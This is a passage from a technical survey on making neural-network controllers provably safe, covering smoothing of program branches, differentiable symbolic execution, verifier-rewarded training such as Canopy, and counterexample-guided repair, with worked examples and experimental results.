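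Their verifier represents a distribution as several sets, each holding a known share of the probability. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 and between 2 and 3 with probability 0.6, and the code adds 5 to x if x > 0.99 and subtracts 5 otherwise. The verifier does not track where x falls within each set, so it bounds the average result from above using the largest possible result from each set, which gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. If the first set ended at 0.99 instead of 1, no value in it would satisfy x > 0.99, and the bound would drop to about 3.2.

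Smoothed proof search prevents this jump by giving each piece of a divided set an extra weight based on its share of the set's volume. The sliver between 0.99 and 1 then gets little weight. At β = 10, the smoothed bounds for the two cases are close, at 2.87 and 2.76, but 2.87 is not a valid bound because the true average could be near 7.2. At β = 1, the values are 7.02 and 2.92, which are nearer to the sound bounds, but the jump returns. The gap between them is 4.1, compared with 4.0 for the sound bounds.

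The search runs Nelder-Mead on the smoothed bounds, multiplies β by a fixed factor below 1, and continues from the best point so far. Once β is small enough, a sound analysis checks the real program. If the proof fails, the search starts again from a new random point.

Chaudhuri and colleagues ran this search from 80 starting points on a thermostat and on an aircraft controller that turns away from another plane and then returns to its course. Each program had three unknown constants. They compared the search with one on the unsmoothed bounds and one that only ran the program on sampled inputs. For the thermostat, smoothing reduced the expected error by a small but statistically significant amount. For the aircraft, it considerably reduced the delay caused by the manoeuvre. It did not significantly improve the proved bound on the probability of a safety violation in either case.

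The search on samples found the thermostats with the lowest error in practice, but they were hard to verify. For 60 of the 80, the proved bound on the probability of a violation was above 2.5 per cent, and for 10 it was above 50 per cent. These experiments are therefore good evidence for using a verifier's bounds during the search, but they don't show that smoothing makes safety easier to prove.

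### Switching and contact without sampling

*DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) passes bell curves through a program and differentiates the result automatically. After each guard, it recomputes the mean and spread of the part of the curve that satisfies the guard, a correction that smooth interpretation omits. It also tracks how variables depend on one another.

A variable with a fixed value, such as a mode number, has zero spread, which would make the calculation non-differentiable, so DeGAS adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. If a variable is exactly 0 and the guard requires it to be at least 0, this noise would send half of the probability down the wrong branch. DeGAS therefore shifts such guards by about 0.03, far more than the noise is likely to move the value. Randone and colleagues prove that the smoothed result is differentiable for programs without loops. A control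 loop with a fixed number of steps can be turned into such a program by writing out each step.

They tested DeGAS on three controlled systems, including a ball that lands on a platform with a spring and a damper. The task was to recover two known parameters from 100 simulated trajectories:

| System and parameters | Start | True values | Found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: switch-on and switch-off temperatures | 15, 22 | 17, 20 | 16.8, 20.0 | 62 |
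| Gearbox: two shift speeds | 8, 12 | 10, 20 | 8.7, 19.2 | 168 |
| Bouncing ball: damping and stiffness | −1, 450 | 7, 400 | 5.3, 409 | 501 |

In another test, the ball had to rebound to a height of at least 7, and the optimiser settled on a damping coefficient of −3.87. This value meets the stated goal but is unrealistic, because a damper with a negative coefficient would speed the ball up instead of slowing it down. A smooth gradient only helps the optimiser meet the objective it is given, so an engineer still has to set limits on the parameters.

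None of these three systems contains a neural network, and each has only two trainable parameters. Nested branches also make the method slow, because they multiply the number of curves. On one benchmark with four parameters and many nested branches, Randone and colleagues' method took 318 seconds, while a standard sampling-based method took three. Their method's average error was 4 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the standard method.

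### Smoothing only the gradient

DiscoGrad, Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's tool for C++ programs, can also leave the branches unchanged and smooth only the gradient. Its "gradient oracle" runs the program many times on slightly perturbed inputs, and each run takes one branch at each guard. The tool records how far each run was from switching branches and how that distance depends on the inputs. It then uses the distances to estimate the density of runs at the point where the guard switches branches.

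In the earlier example of a motor that switches off at time θ, about 10 of 100 random moments would fall within 0.05 seconds of θ. That is a tenth of the runs in a band 0.1 seconds wide, so the density is 1. The tool multiplies the density by the difference in output between runs on either side of the guard and by the derivative of the guard's condition. This product estimates the boundary term that a pathwise gradient leaves out, so the tool adds it to the average pathwise gradient.

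In one of Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's four test problems, a neural network with 82 weights is trained to control an air conditioner for ten time steps, choosing at each step whether to cool and how strongly. The on/off choice alone allows 1,024 sequences. A window opens at random and lets heat in or out. The best controllers came from smooth interpretation with eight tracked paths and from a simple black-box method, which perturbs all the weights at random and compares the program's outputs. Training on the pathwise gradient alone made little progress at first but came close to the other methods by the end. The gradient for the cooling power was apparently enough to train much of the controller.

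The gradient oracle did best on a traffic problem whose parameters are the timings of traffic lights. With 1,600 lights, it improved the traffic flow much faster than the black-box method, because it can attribute each change to the lights that contributed to it. On an epidemic model with 102 parameters, both methods had trouble estimating the gradient, and a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, found a good solution fastest.

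Running time varies as widely as accuracy. The slowdown per sample or tracked path ranged from about a factor of two to several orders of magnitude relative to an ordinary run. The versions of smooth interpretation that merge paths were the slowest. Discarding the least likely paths was up to a hundred times faster, though less accurate. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger conclude that smooth interpretation works best for programs with limited branching or programs where the choice of branch has a limited effect.

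The oracle has a different weakness in that it needs enough runs near each guard, and deeply nested branches may receive very few. Large jumps are also a problem. In a simulation of people leaving a room, Andelfinger and Kreikemeyer found that the oracle captured sharp spikes in the gradient with three pedestrians but gave noisier estimates with ten. Ignoring the largest jumps improved the estimates.

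These experiments all minimise an average cost, not a worst-case safety loss.

### Computing the boundary term exactly

Sampling near a guard is unnecessary when the boundary term can be derived as a formula. Bangaru and colleagues built the language Teg for this purpose. Teg represents an average over a continuous input as an integral rather than a sum over samples, and its compiler differentiates the integral before computing any numbers.

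The derivative of a step is a Dirac delta, a spike with zero width and an area of one. Integrating an expression multiplied by this spike gives the expression's value at the jump. For the motor, the compiler starts with the integral of "1 if x < θ, otherwise 0" for x from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to θ produces a spike at x = θ, whose integral is 1 if θ lies between 0 and 1 and 0 otherwise. With two inputs and a guard such as ax + by + c > 0, the derivative is an integral along the line where the guard switches.

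Bangaru and colleagues used Teg to find the path of a bouncing ball, letting contact occur at any time rather than only at fixed time steps. The compiler handles guards that are linear in the variables of integration. For other guards, the programmer must supply a smooth, invertible change of variables. A guard on the output of a ReLU network usually fits neither case, since the network has kinks and many inputs can give the same output. The formulas can also grow rapidly with the number of jumps.

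Michel and colleagues address part of this in a later language, Potto, which can compile parts of a program separately. They give a controller that switches on and off as one example of a process that needs such derivatives. Most probabilistic programming languages still exclude these guards. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its own language and of three established ones, Pyro, ProbTorch and Gen.

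### Borrowing a slope for rounded values

For rounding, engineers often use a cruder method, the straight-through gradient. The program still rounds when it runs, but differentiation treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. For example, suppose a valve moves in steps of 0.1, its target position is 0.57, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. A command of 0.53 moves the valve to 0.5. The true slope of the loss is zero, but the straight-through slope is 2 × (0.5 − 0.57) = −0.14, so training raises the command.

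Once the command passes 0.55, the valve moves to 0.6 and the slope changes sign. Training then lowers the command again, and the valve keeps switching between 0.5 and 0.6, although 0.6 is clearly better. A shrinking step size stops the switching, but the command may settle on either side of 0.55.

The same idea works for guards. The program executes the real branch, and only the derivative comes from the sigmoid mixture. At x = −5 and y = 0.9, training uses the real value of 5 instead of −2.1, and the mixture's slope of about −3.7 pushes y up towards the safe branch. At x = 5 and y = 3, z is 0, so training makes no change. This avoids both of the mixed program's errors on these runs. However, the slope is not the derivative of the loss that the program computes, so even a very small step may fail to reduce that loss. Choosing β also remains a problem, because a narrow sigmoid has almost no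 slope when y is far from the guard.

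## Differentiable symbolic execution: sampling the program's paths

A smoothed program mixes the results of different branches, although a single run takes only one branch at each guard. Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE), which Yang and Chaudhuri developed for programs that contain neural networks, keeps the branches separate by picking one at random at each guard and following it with a set of states. DSE leaves the code on each branch unchanged, and only the probability of picking a branch varies smoothly with the network's parameters.

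### Running a program on boxes

Symbolic execution, a standard technique for analysing programs, runs a program on symbolic states. Each state pairs a location in the program with a condition that many values of the variables can satisfy. In DSE, the condition is that the variables lie in a box. At a branch, the analysis keeps the part of the box that satisfies the branch's guard, then applies the branch's update with interval arithmetic. The resulting sequence of boxes, called a symbolic trajectory, over-approximates the runs that take this sequence of branches.

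Suppose interval analysis bounds the network's output y between −2 and 2 in the small program from earlier, which requires z ≤ 1. One symbolic trajectory covers y from −2 to 1, takes the x + 10 branch and is unsafe. The other covers y from 1 to 2, takes the x − 5 branch and is safe.

An ordinary symbolic executor searches the trajectories systematically. The thermostat program has about a million conceivable paths, too many to follow at every training step, so DSE draws a sample of them:

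1. Cover the starting states with one or more boxes, and pick a box with probability proportional to its volume.
2. At a guard that splits the box, pick each branch with probability equal to the share of the box's volume on that side. If only one branch is possible, take it.
3. Cut the box down to the chosen side, apply the update, and continue to the end of the program.
4. Add up the violations of all the boxes along the way.

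For the guard y ≤ 1 and a box from −2 to 2, three quarters of the box lies on the unsafe side, so the unsafe branch has probability 0.75 and the safe branch 0.25.

The share of the box where a guard holds is easy to compute when the guard tests a single variable. A guard such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 cuts the box diagonally, and computing the volume of the resulting shape is intractable in many dimensions. DSE therefore stores the sum in a new variable and uses that variable's range. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 0 and 2 and the branch gets probability 0.25, although the guard holds on only an eighth of the square. DSE treats an argmax as nested comparisons and handles each one the same way.

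These probabilities therefore do not estimate how often real runs take a branch. A network that outputs 2 for nearly every input but dips to −2 on one short stretch has the same output box, so its unsafe branch would also get probability 0.75. This is useful for a worst-case requirement, because a rarely taken unsafe branch is sampled far more often than it would be in random testing.

### An average in place of the maximum

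Let p(τ) be the probability of drawing the symbolic trajectory τ, which is the product of the probabilities of all the choices along it. Let U(τ) be its violation. DSE replaces the safety loss C(θ) with

C#(θ) = sum over all τ of p(τ)·U(τ)

U is meant to measure the worst case within each path. C# averages U across paths, so it has a slope where the maximum has none. In the example, z can exceed its limit by 14 on the unsafe path and never exceeds it on the other, so C# is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5.

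The true worst violation is 14, so C# is not an upper bound on it, and a small C# does not guarantee that the worst violation is small. But if C# is exactly zero, no path with positive probability contains a violation.

Yang and Chaudhuri's implementation scores a box differently. If part of the box is safe, the score is the unsafe share of its volume. If the whole box is unsafe, the score is 1 plus the distance from the safe set to the nearest point of the box. For z between 5 and 15 this gives 5 instead of 14, so the score reflects the mildest violation in an unsafe box. The calculations here use 14, which matches the definition of the safety loss. Using 5 would shrink the loss and its slope proportionally in this example.

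### The two parts of the gradient

Both p and U depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇C# = sum of p(τ)·∇U(τ) + sum of U(τ)·∇p(τ)

Sampling can estimate the first sum directly, because it is an average over paths drawn with probability p. The second contains ∇p where an average needs p. But the derivative of log p is ∇p/p, so ∇p equals p·∇log p, and the gradient becomes

∇C# = average of ∇U(τ) + average of U(τ)·∇log p(τ)

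The second average is a score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, a common tool in reinforcement learning. It uses the value of U on each sampled path but not its slope, so it works even if the outcome jumps from path to path. According to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, such estimators apply to both continuous and discrete random variables and are correct on average under quite general conditions, but they can be very noisy. Yang and Chaudhuri also need the first average because a path's violation depends on θ, whereas the classic estimator assumes that the outcome of a given sample does not.

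The first part of the gradient makes a path safer by changing the arithmetic along it, and the second makes an unsafe path less likely. In the thermostat, the first part can adjust the heating power and the second can adjust the switch value, which had no gradient before. Suppose the box for the switch value runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and the code heats when the value exceeds 0.5, so it heats with probability 0.6. If a change in the weights raises both limits by 0.05, the probability rises to 0.7.

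For the small program, let the output box run from c − 2 to c + 2, where c is the trainable parameter. For c between −1 and 3, the unsafe branch has probability (3 − c)/4, so

C#(c) = 14 × (3 − c)/4 = 3.5 × (3 − c)

At c = 0 the loss is 10.5 and its slope is −3.5. The violations on the two paths are constants (14 and 0), so the whole slope comes from the second part, the boundary term. For an output spread evenly over the box, this term has size 14 × 1/4 × 1 = 3.5, the product of the jump, the density and the speed. The joined bound was flat at 14 over this whole range, so certified training got a zero gradient.

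The width of the box now determines how far from the guard a slope exists, as β does in a smoothed program. Below c = −1, the whole box lies on the unsafe side and the slope is zero again.

### How noisy the estimate is

One can compute the gradient exactly when there are only two paths, but for a long program one has to estimate it from samples. On the unsafe path, the derivative of log p is −1/(3 − c), so at c = 0 each unsafe sample contributes −14/3, or about −4.7, and each safe sample contributes 0. The average is −3.5, and an estimate from 50 samples is typically off by about 0.3.

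The estimate gets worse as the program gets safer. At c = 2.96, the unsafe path has probability 0.01. The slope is still −3.5, but it comes from rare samples that contribute −350 each. A batch of 50 samples misses the unsafe path about 60 per cent of the time, and then both the estimated loss and the estimated gradient are zero. A batch with one unsafe sample gives −7, twice the correct slope. Averaged over many batches, the estimates still move c in the right direction, but a training run that stops when the estimated loss is zero can stop too early.

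Long paths add another kind of noise. The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum with one term per guard, and the estimator multiplies every term by the violation of the whole path. It therefore penalizes a decision in the thermostat's last step for overheating that happened ten steps earlier. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a review of such methods, contrasts this with the pathwise gradient, which includes only the routes by which a parameter affects the cost function and so can have much lower variance. This advantage can disappear if the cost function is very steep. Yang and Chaudhuri used none of the known techniques for reducing the noise, but suggest them as a next step.

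### Setting the penalty weight

Training minimises Q(θ) + λC#(θ), and the result depends on λ. Take the network y = c − 0.4x from before, whose data loss is c² + 3. The total is

c² + 3 + 3.5λ(3 − c)

which is smallest at c = 1.75λ until c reaches 3. With λ = 1, training stops at c = 1.75, where the unsafe branch still has probability 0.31. Any λ above about 1.7 brings c to 3. At exactly 3, the starting state x = 5 gives y = 1 and still takes the unsafe branch, but that part of the box has zero width, so C# is zero. A small margin in the guard during training would avoid this edge case.

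Yang and Chaudhuri treat the choice of λ as a game between two players. One chooses parameters to minimise the total loss, and the other chooses λ, up to a fixed limit, to maximise it. In each round, the method trains a network for the current λ and adds it to a mixture of all the networks so far. It then compares the mixture's loss under the worst-case λ with the lowest loss that retraining could achieve at the average λ. If the difference is below a tolerance, the method stops. Otherwise, it updates λ and starts another round.

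A mixture is a controller that draws one of its stored parameter settings at random before each run. The method uses mixtures because the theory of such games requires that any two choices can be averaged, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Finally, the method returns the single setting with the highest probability in the mixture. Violations are never negative, so if the mixture's safety loss is exactly zero, every setting in it also has a safety loss of zero. However, the method solves the game only to within a tolerance, and its guarantee assumes that each round finds the best possible parameters, which gradient descent on a neural network does not ensure.

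In their experiments, Yang and Chaudhuri minimised Q + C#, which amounts to fixing λ at 1. The experiments therefore tested path sampling but not the game.

### Five small programs

Yang and Chaudhuri mainly compare DSE with DiffAI+, their extension of DiffAI. DiffAI has no rule for general conditional statements, so DiffAI+ cuts a box to fit each branch's guard and joins the results after the branches. DiffAI+ was trained on 100 boxes of starting states, whereas DSE was trained with one box for the whole starting set and 50 trajectories drawn from it. Both methods used interval arithmetic.

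After training, a separate and sound analysis split the starting set much more finely, usually into 10,000 boxes, and built symbolic trajectories from each one to measure the provably safe portion. The following results are for networks with about 33,000, half a million and two million parameters, in that order, trained on the safety loss alone:

| Program | Requirement | DiffAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
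| z = 10 if y ≤ 1, else z = 1 | z ≤ 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| z = x + 10 if y ≤ 1, else z = x − 5 | z ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.73 |
| z = 10 − y if y ≤ 1, else z = 1 | z ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| z = 1 if y ≤ −1, else z = 2 + y² | z ≤ 1 | 0, 0, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.97 |
| z = y if y ≤ 1, else z = −10 | −5 ≤ z ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

DiffAI+ does as well as DSE only on the program with z = 10 − y, where the pathwise gradient already points towards safety.

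With z = 2 + y², following the ordinary slope leads to y = 0, where z is 2 and still too large. Safety requires y to be at most −1, but moving y from 0 to −1 raises z to 3. DSE can favour the safe branch directly, though some of its training runs still got stuck at y = 0. Yang and Chaudhuri attribute the 0.58 for DiffAI+ to luck, because some of the largest networks happened to start with all their outputs in the safe branch.

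DSE fell short on the program with z = x + 10, which is nearly the running example, for the same reason as at c = 2.96. In some runs the unsafe branch became so unlikely that no samples took it anymore, so the estimated safety loss settled at zero while a small part of the output range remained unsafe.

Network size made little difference to training speed. An epoch, or one round of training, took 0.09 seconds for the smallest network and 0.11 for the largest, and about 200 epochs were enough.

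### Four control tasks

The larger tests resemble real control code. For each one, Yang and Chaudhuri first wrote a program that contained no neural networks and provably met the requirement, then replaced some of its modules with networks.

- In the thermostat, two networks with 4,933 parameters in total must keep a room between 55 and 83 degrees for 20 steps, starting from 60 to 64.
- In the aircraft task, a network with 8,836 parameters chooses among four manoeuvres for 15 steps to avoid a second aircraft.
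- In the racetrack task, two cars must avoid the walls and each other for 20 steps. Their networks have 4,547 parameters in total.
- In cartpole, a network must keep a cart within 0.1 of the centre for ten steps. The plant is a linear approximation with four state variables.

The training examples for the thermostat and the aircraft came from running the original programs, and those for cartpole came from an expert controller. The racetrack examples came from a route planner that avoids walls but ignores the other car, so adding more of them would not teach a network to keep the two cars apart.

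| Task and number of examples | Provably safe, DiffAI+ | Provably safe, DSE | Test data loss, DiffAI+ | Test data loss, DSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 200 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Thermostat, 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft, 150 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Aircraft, 7,500 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Racetrack, 200 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Racetrack, 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
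| Racetrack, 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

DSE's gain in safety came with little loss of accuracy on these three tasks. DSE usually fitted its training examples less closely than DiffAI+, but the two were about equal on new inputs. For the aircraft, the safety loss even seems to have helped training escape poor solutions where it would have stayed with the data loss alone. In Cartpole, however, safety and accuracy conflicted, and the data loss rose as the provably safe portion grew.

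DiffAI+ did best on the thermostat with 10,000 examples, but its results varied widely and in the worst run nothing was provably safe. Yang and Chaudhuri credit its better runs there mainly to the data loss. Their further tests support the view that DSE's safety did not come from the data. When they trained the aircraft controller on 7,500 examples, 49 per cent of them unsafe, the provably safe portion was 1.00 for DSE and zero for both DiffAI+ and a network trained on the data loss alone. In a similar test on the thermostat with 10,000 examples, the provably safe portion was 0.99 for DSE, 0.46 for DiffAI+ and 0.59 for the data loss alone.

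DSE was also faster than DiffAI+, though neither was quick for networks this small. DSE took less than an hour on the thermostat, less than 90 minutes on the aircraft and about 13 hours on the racetrack. DiffAI+ took more than 90 minutes, two hours and 17 hours, respectively.

A large number of conceivable paths did not in itself prevent DSE from performing well. Adding a third branch to the thermostat, with separate code for low and high heat, increased the number of paths from about a million to 3.5 billion. With 200 examples, DSE still reached 0.99, while the other two methods both reached 0.66.

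### When finer boxes remove the gradient

DSE learns from a guard only while some box lies on both sides of it, so a more precise analysis can make learning harder. For example, a network might output c + 0.25x − 0.15x, with separate neurons for the two products. This equals c + 0.1x, which stays within 0.5 of c for x between −5 and 5. Interval arithmetic treats the products as independent and returns the box from c − 2 to c + 2.

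At c = 0, every real run of the small program is unsafe, since no output exceeds 0.5. DSE still gives the safe branch a probability of 0.25 because the box reaches 2, and the slope of −3.5 pushes c upwards. Cutting the range of x into four equal pieces lowers every upper bound on y to 0.875 or less, so all four pieces take the unsafe branch with certainty and the gradient is zero. The tighter bounds are more accurate, but they leave no gradient to move c towards safety.

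The first of the five small programs must have relied on this looseness. All the networks started on the unsafe side of its guard, and its violations are constants, so only the branch probabilities have a slope. If the box for y had also ended at 1, DSE could not have learned anything. DSE did learn, so the box must have extended beyond the real outputs.

A variant of the thermostat shows the problem in a control loop. Its starting temperatures ranged only from 60 to 60.1. With 200 examples, DSE, DiffAI+ and training on data alone all had a provably safe portion of 0.33. With 10,000 examples, all three reached 1.

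In the other variant, the loop had 40 steps instead of 20. Every choice at a guard cuts the box, so after many choices it can be narrow enough to fall entirely on one side of each later guard. With 200 examples, DSE got stuck in some runs with a very large safety loss and no gradient from the guards to reduce it. Its provably safe portion was 0.36, compared with zero for the other two methods. With 10,000 examples, DSE reached 0.99, compared with 0.67 for data alone and zero for DiffAI+, so here the gradient of DiffAI+'s safety loss reduced the provably safe portion.

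Coarse boxes thus help learning, while fine ones help proof. Training with one box and checking with 10,000 is a workable compromise for a small starting set. Yang and Chaudhuri propose splitting adaptively and replacing boxes with zonotopes. Zonotopes would track the link between state and command, but this may leave fewer guards with a gradient.

### What the final check establishes

Sampling can miss a path, so a training loss of zero does not prove that the finished controller is safe. That requires the separate sound analysis. A provably safe portion of 0.99 means that this analysis could not prove safety for about one symbolic trajectory in a hundred. The safety property covers every starting state, so such a controller has not been proved to satisfy it. The figure counts symbolic trajectories without weighting them by how often real runs follow them, so it is not the probability of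 a safe run.

The unproved trajectories may also be harmless. In a version of cartpole where the pole had to stay nearly upright, the provably safe portion was 0.67 for training on data alone, 0.62 for DiffAI+ and 0.78 for DSE. For each method, all 100 randomly sampled runs were safe. The boxes may have been too loose to prove the rest safe, although 100 runs could easily miss a rare fault.

More splitting would tighten the check, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of starting variables. In the code that Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) released, N divisions per variable give Nᵏ boxes for k variables. At 20 divisions per variable, cartpole needs 160,000 boxes, and a quadrotor with 12 variables would need about 4 × 10¹⁵.

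The method also needs the program's source code, because it cuts boxes at every guard. It would not work on another company's compiled route planner, for example. Each update must be differentiable in θ, so an engineer has to first rewrite a rounding step or a lookup table as explicit branches.

### Related estimators and later work

Other researchers have also combined a pathwise gradient with a score-function term. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) replaces a fixed switching condition with a random choice of branch and learns the branch probabilities. In one example, training recovers the original deterministic switch. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) considers controllers that choose both a mode and a continuous command. The network outputs one command for each mode. The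 score function trains the choice of mode, and the pathwise gradient trains the commands. In both methods the model or controller is random during training, whereas in DSE the randomness exists only in the analysis and the program stays deterministic.

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping the Coins*, address the problem of rare paths. They train networks inside physical simulators with hard switches, such as a power line that disconnects when overloaded. Their method, EventFlip, adds a little random noise to each threshold, so that a switch near its threshold behaves like a biased coin. It then returns to a stored state just before the switch, forces the opposite outcome, runs the simulator to the end and records how much the loss changes. Multiplying this change by the slope of the coin's probability gives the switch's contribution to the gradient.

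In the small program, forcing the other branch would always show a difference of 14. Multiplying that by the probability's slope of −1/4 gives −3.5 from a single sample, even at c = 2.96, where DSE usually detects nothing. Each switch tested requires an additional partial run, so Gao and colleagues test only a sample of the switches near their thresholds. With the same total amount of simulation for every method, EventFlip's error was lower than that of the best of 12 competitors by factors of 1.4 to 1.5 on simulations of a power-grid failure, a detonation wave and a wave of electrical activity in brain tissue. These tasks measure how well a simulator fits reference data on average. The results are promising evidence for the estimator, but the tasks involve no sets of states and no proof of safety.

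In a talk titled *Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Chaudhuri (2023) argued for making verification part of the learning loop, because a model may not satisfy a correctness property that its training objective omits. He also mentioned continuing work on reactive software, programs that keep responding to their surroundings. Yang later applied verification during training to network traffic in a system called Canopy.

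*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) handles plants whose equations are unknown. Its method, CAROL, learns a neural model of the plant while it trains the controller. It assumes that every sensor reading may be wrong by up to a fixed amount and uses boxes to compute the lowest total reward that such errors could cause. Suppose the state is 1, the controller's action equals its sensor reading, each action adds to the state, and the reward at each step is state plus action. Without errors, the rewards for the first two steps are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, which total 6. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5, the boxes give a total between 4 and 8, so the guaranteed reward is 4.

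CAROL penalises the gap between the normal and the guaranteed reward. Unlike the DSE experiments, it adjusts λ during training, raising it when the gap exceeds the permitted size and lowering it otherwise. It doesn't need to sample paths, because both the controller and the learned plant are networks without branching code around them. It trains with plain intervals and uses the tighter CROWN bounds for the final check.

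On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, deliberately corrupted sensor readings reduced the underlying learning algorithm's average reward from 4,052 to 406, but reduced CAROL's only from 5,697 to 5,362. Yang and colleagues certified the controllers only for sensor errors of 1/255, less than a tenth of those used in training. Even for these smaller errors, Ant's guaranteed reward was already poor at a horizon of ten steps, and the guarantees weaken as the horizon grows. They also hold only with a certain probability, because the learned model can differ from the real plant.

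## Learning from a verifier's verdict, and repairing a controller that fails

DSE needs a derivative for every update in the program. A learner can avoid this requirement by using only the verifier's output, such as a score or a set of states from which the controller fails.

### A reward for the share that can be proved

A computer that sends data over a network has to decide how much to send before the receiver confirms that earlier data arrived. This limit is the congestion window. If it is too large, packets queue up and some get lost. If it is too small, part of the link's capacity goes unused. TCP Cubic, a hand-written algorithm, adjusts the window mainly in response to lost packets. Orca, a learned controller, corrects Cubic's choice at regular intervals. Its network reads measurements such as throughput and queuing delay and returns a number a between −1 and 1. The sender then uses

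window = 2²ᵃ × (window suggested by TCP Cubic)

so the network can cut the suggested window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found in *C3* that Orca can behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. Random errors of at most 5 per cent in the delay reading made it leave much of a link idle. In another test, with no added errors, Cubic's window was above 100, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50. They therefore retrained Orca's network with a verifier in the loop, and called the resulting system C3 and later *Canopy*.

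Canopy trained one model for a performance property with two rules, based on a delay scale from 0 to 1. The window must not grow if the delay has been at least 0.75 for the last several readings, and must not shrink if the delay has been at most 0.25 for those readings. Canopy trained a second model for robustness, which requires that an error of up to 5 per cent in the delay readings change the window by at most 1 per cent.

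At each training step, the verifier replaces the delay readings with a box that covers every delay the rule applies to, and keeps the other inputs at their measured values. Interval analysis then gives a range for *a*, and the formula converts that range into a range of windows. The verifier uses Cubic's latest output, so it doesn't need to analyse Cubic's code.

Suppose the previous window was 100, Cubic suggests 120, and a lies between −0.3 and 0.1. The new window then lies between 79 and 138, which is a change of −21 to +38. At high delay the window must not grow, and about 36 per cent of this range complies. That share is the verifier's reward. Training maximises

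(1 − λ) × (Orca's ordinary reward) + λ × (the verifier's reward)

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments. Reinforcement learning needs only the value of this sum, not its derivative.

A reward for complete proofs alone would rarely be positive, so the share gives the learner a useful signal more often. But it can still be flat. If a lies between 0 and 0.1, every possible window is larger than the old one and the reward is 0, and lowering both limits by 0.05 leaves it at 0.

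To evaluate the result, Yang and colleagues cut the delay range into 50 pieces at every step of 22 network traces and counted the pieces for which the verifier could prove the property. The ranges below cover different kinds of trace and buffer sizes:

| Rule | Pieces proved, Orca (%) | Pieces proved, Canopy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No growth at high delay | 24–44 | 54–69 |
| No cut at low delay | 14–43 | 67–75 |

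All 50 pieces passed the robustness check at fewer than 5 per cent of steps with Orca and at 44 to 70 per cent with Canopy. This is a large improvement, but Canopy's controllers do not provably satisfy either property on all inputs, and Yang and colleagues consider such a guarantee improbable in practice. The properties also apply only to single decisions, and a proof about a whole run would need a model of the network that carries the traffic, which Canopy does not have.

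Canopy's performance relative to Orca depends on the link. On real-world traces with large buffers, Canopy used 7.5 per cent less bandwidth, but its 95th-percentile delays on large-buffer links were 29 to 78 per cent lower. With small buffers, it had lower delays and used slightly more bandwidth. Raising λ to 0.75 reduced delays by a further 42 per cent and bandwidth use by 10 per cent. Verification also slowed training from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca without the verifier's reward, its ordinary reward rose while the share the verifier could prove fell, so improving average performance did not improve worst-case behaviour.

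### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier can also return a counterexample, which is an input or state where the controller breaks the requirement. The counterexample can then be added to the training data and the controller retrained and verified again, until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. If each counterexample is labeled with a correct action, training needs gradients only through the network, so branches in the surrounding code don't interfere with training, but this requires someone to know the correct action.

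*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether such a repair loop must end. In its version, each round finds the best parameters that satisfy the requirement at every counterexample so far. If the loop ends, the final round's parameters are also the best that satisfy the full requirement. Whether it ends depends on the model and on which counterexample the verifier returns.

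Suppose a model with one parameter θ computes θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the smallest θ for which the output is never negative. The solution is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, a verifier that returns the worst violation reports x = 1, and the next round sets θ to 1 and finishes. A verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might instead report x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Each report is a real violation, and each round raises θ just enough to remove it, so θ never exceeds 1/2 and the loop never ends.

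Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear models and single neurons under linear requirements when it uses worst-case counterexamples. In these cases, the worst violation can always be found at one of the input set's finitely many corners. In a larger network, it can lie anywhere in the set and can move after every update. Boetius and colleagues also showed that the loop may never end if the input set is unbounded, but they could not settle whether it always ends for networks with bounded inputs, a case that covers most practical requirements.

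Their experiments repaired ACAS Xu networks and a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the theoretical weakness of stopping at the first violation did not appear. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of repair rounds, but each search took so long that stopping early was usually faster overall. The requirements in these experiments apply to single executions of a network, not to a control loop.

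Retraining can also spoil behaviour elsewhere because every parameter affects the output at many inputs. In the earlier network y = c − 0.4x, correcting the output at x = 5 means raising c, which raises the output at every other x by the same amount. Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data reduces such side effects but does not rule them out.

### The losing set

In a control loop, a counterexample shows where a run fails, which may be long after the mistake. The losing set contains all states from which no action by the controller can prevent the system from eventually reaching an unsafe state. To stay safe, a controller must keep out of this larger set.

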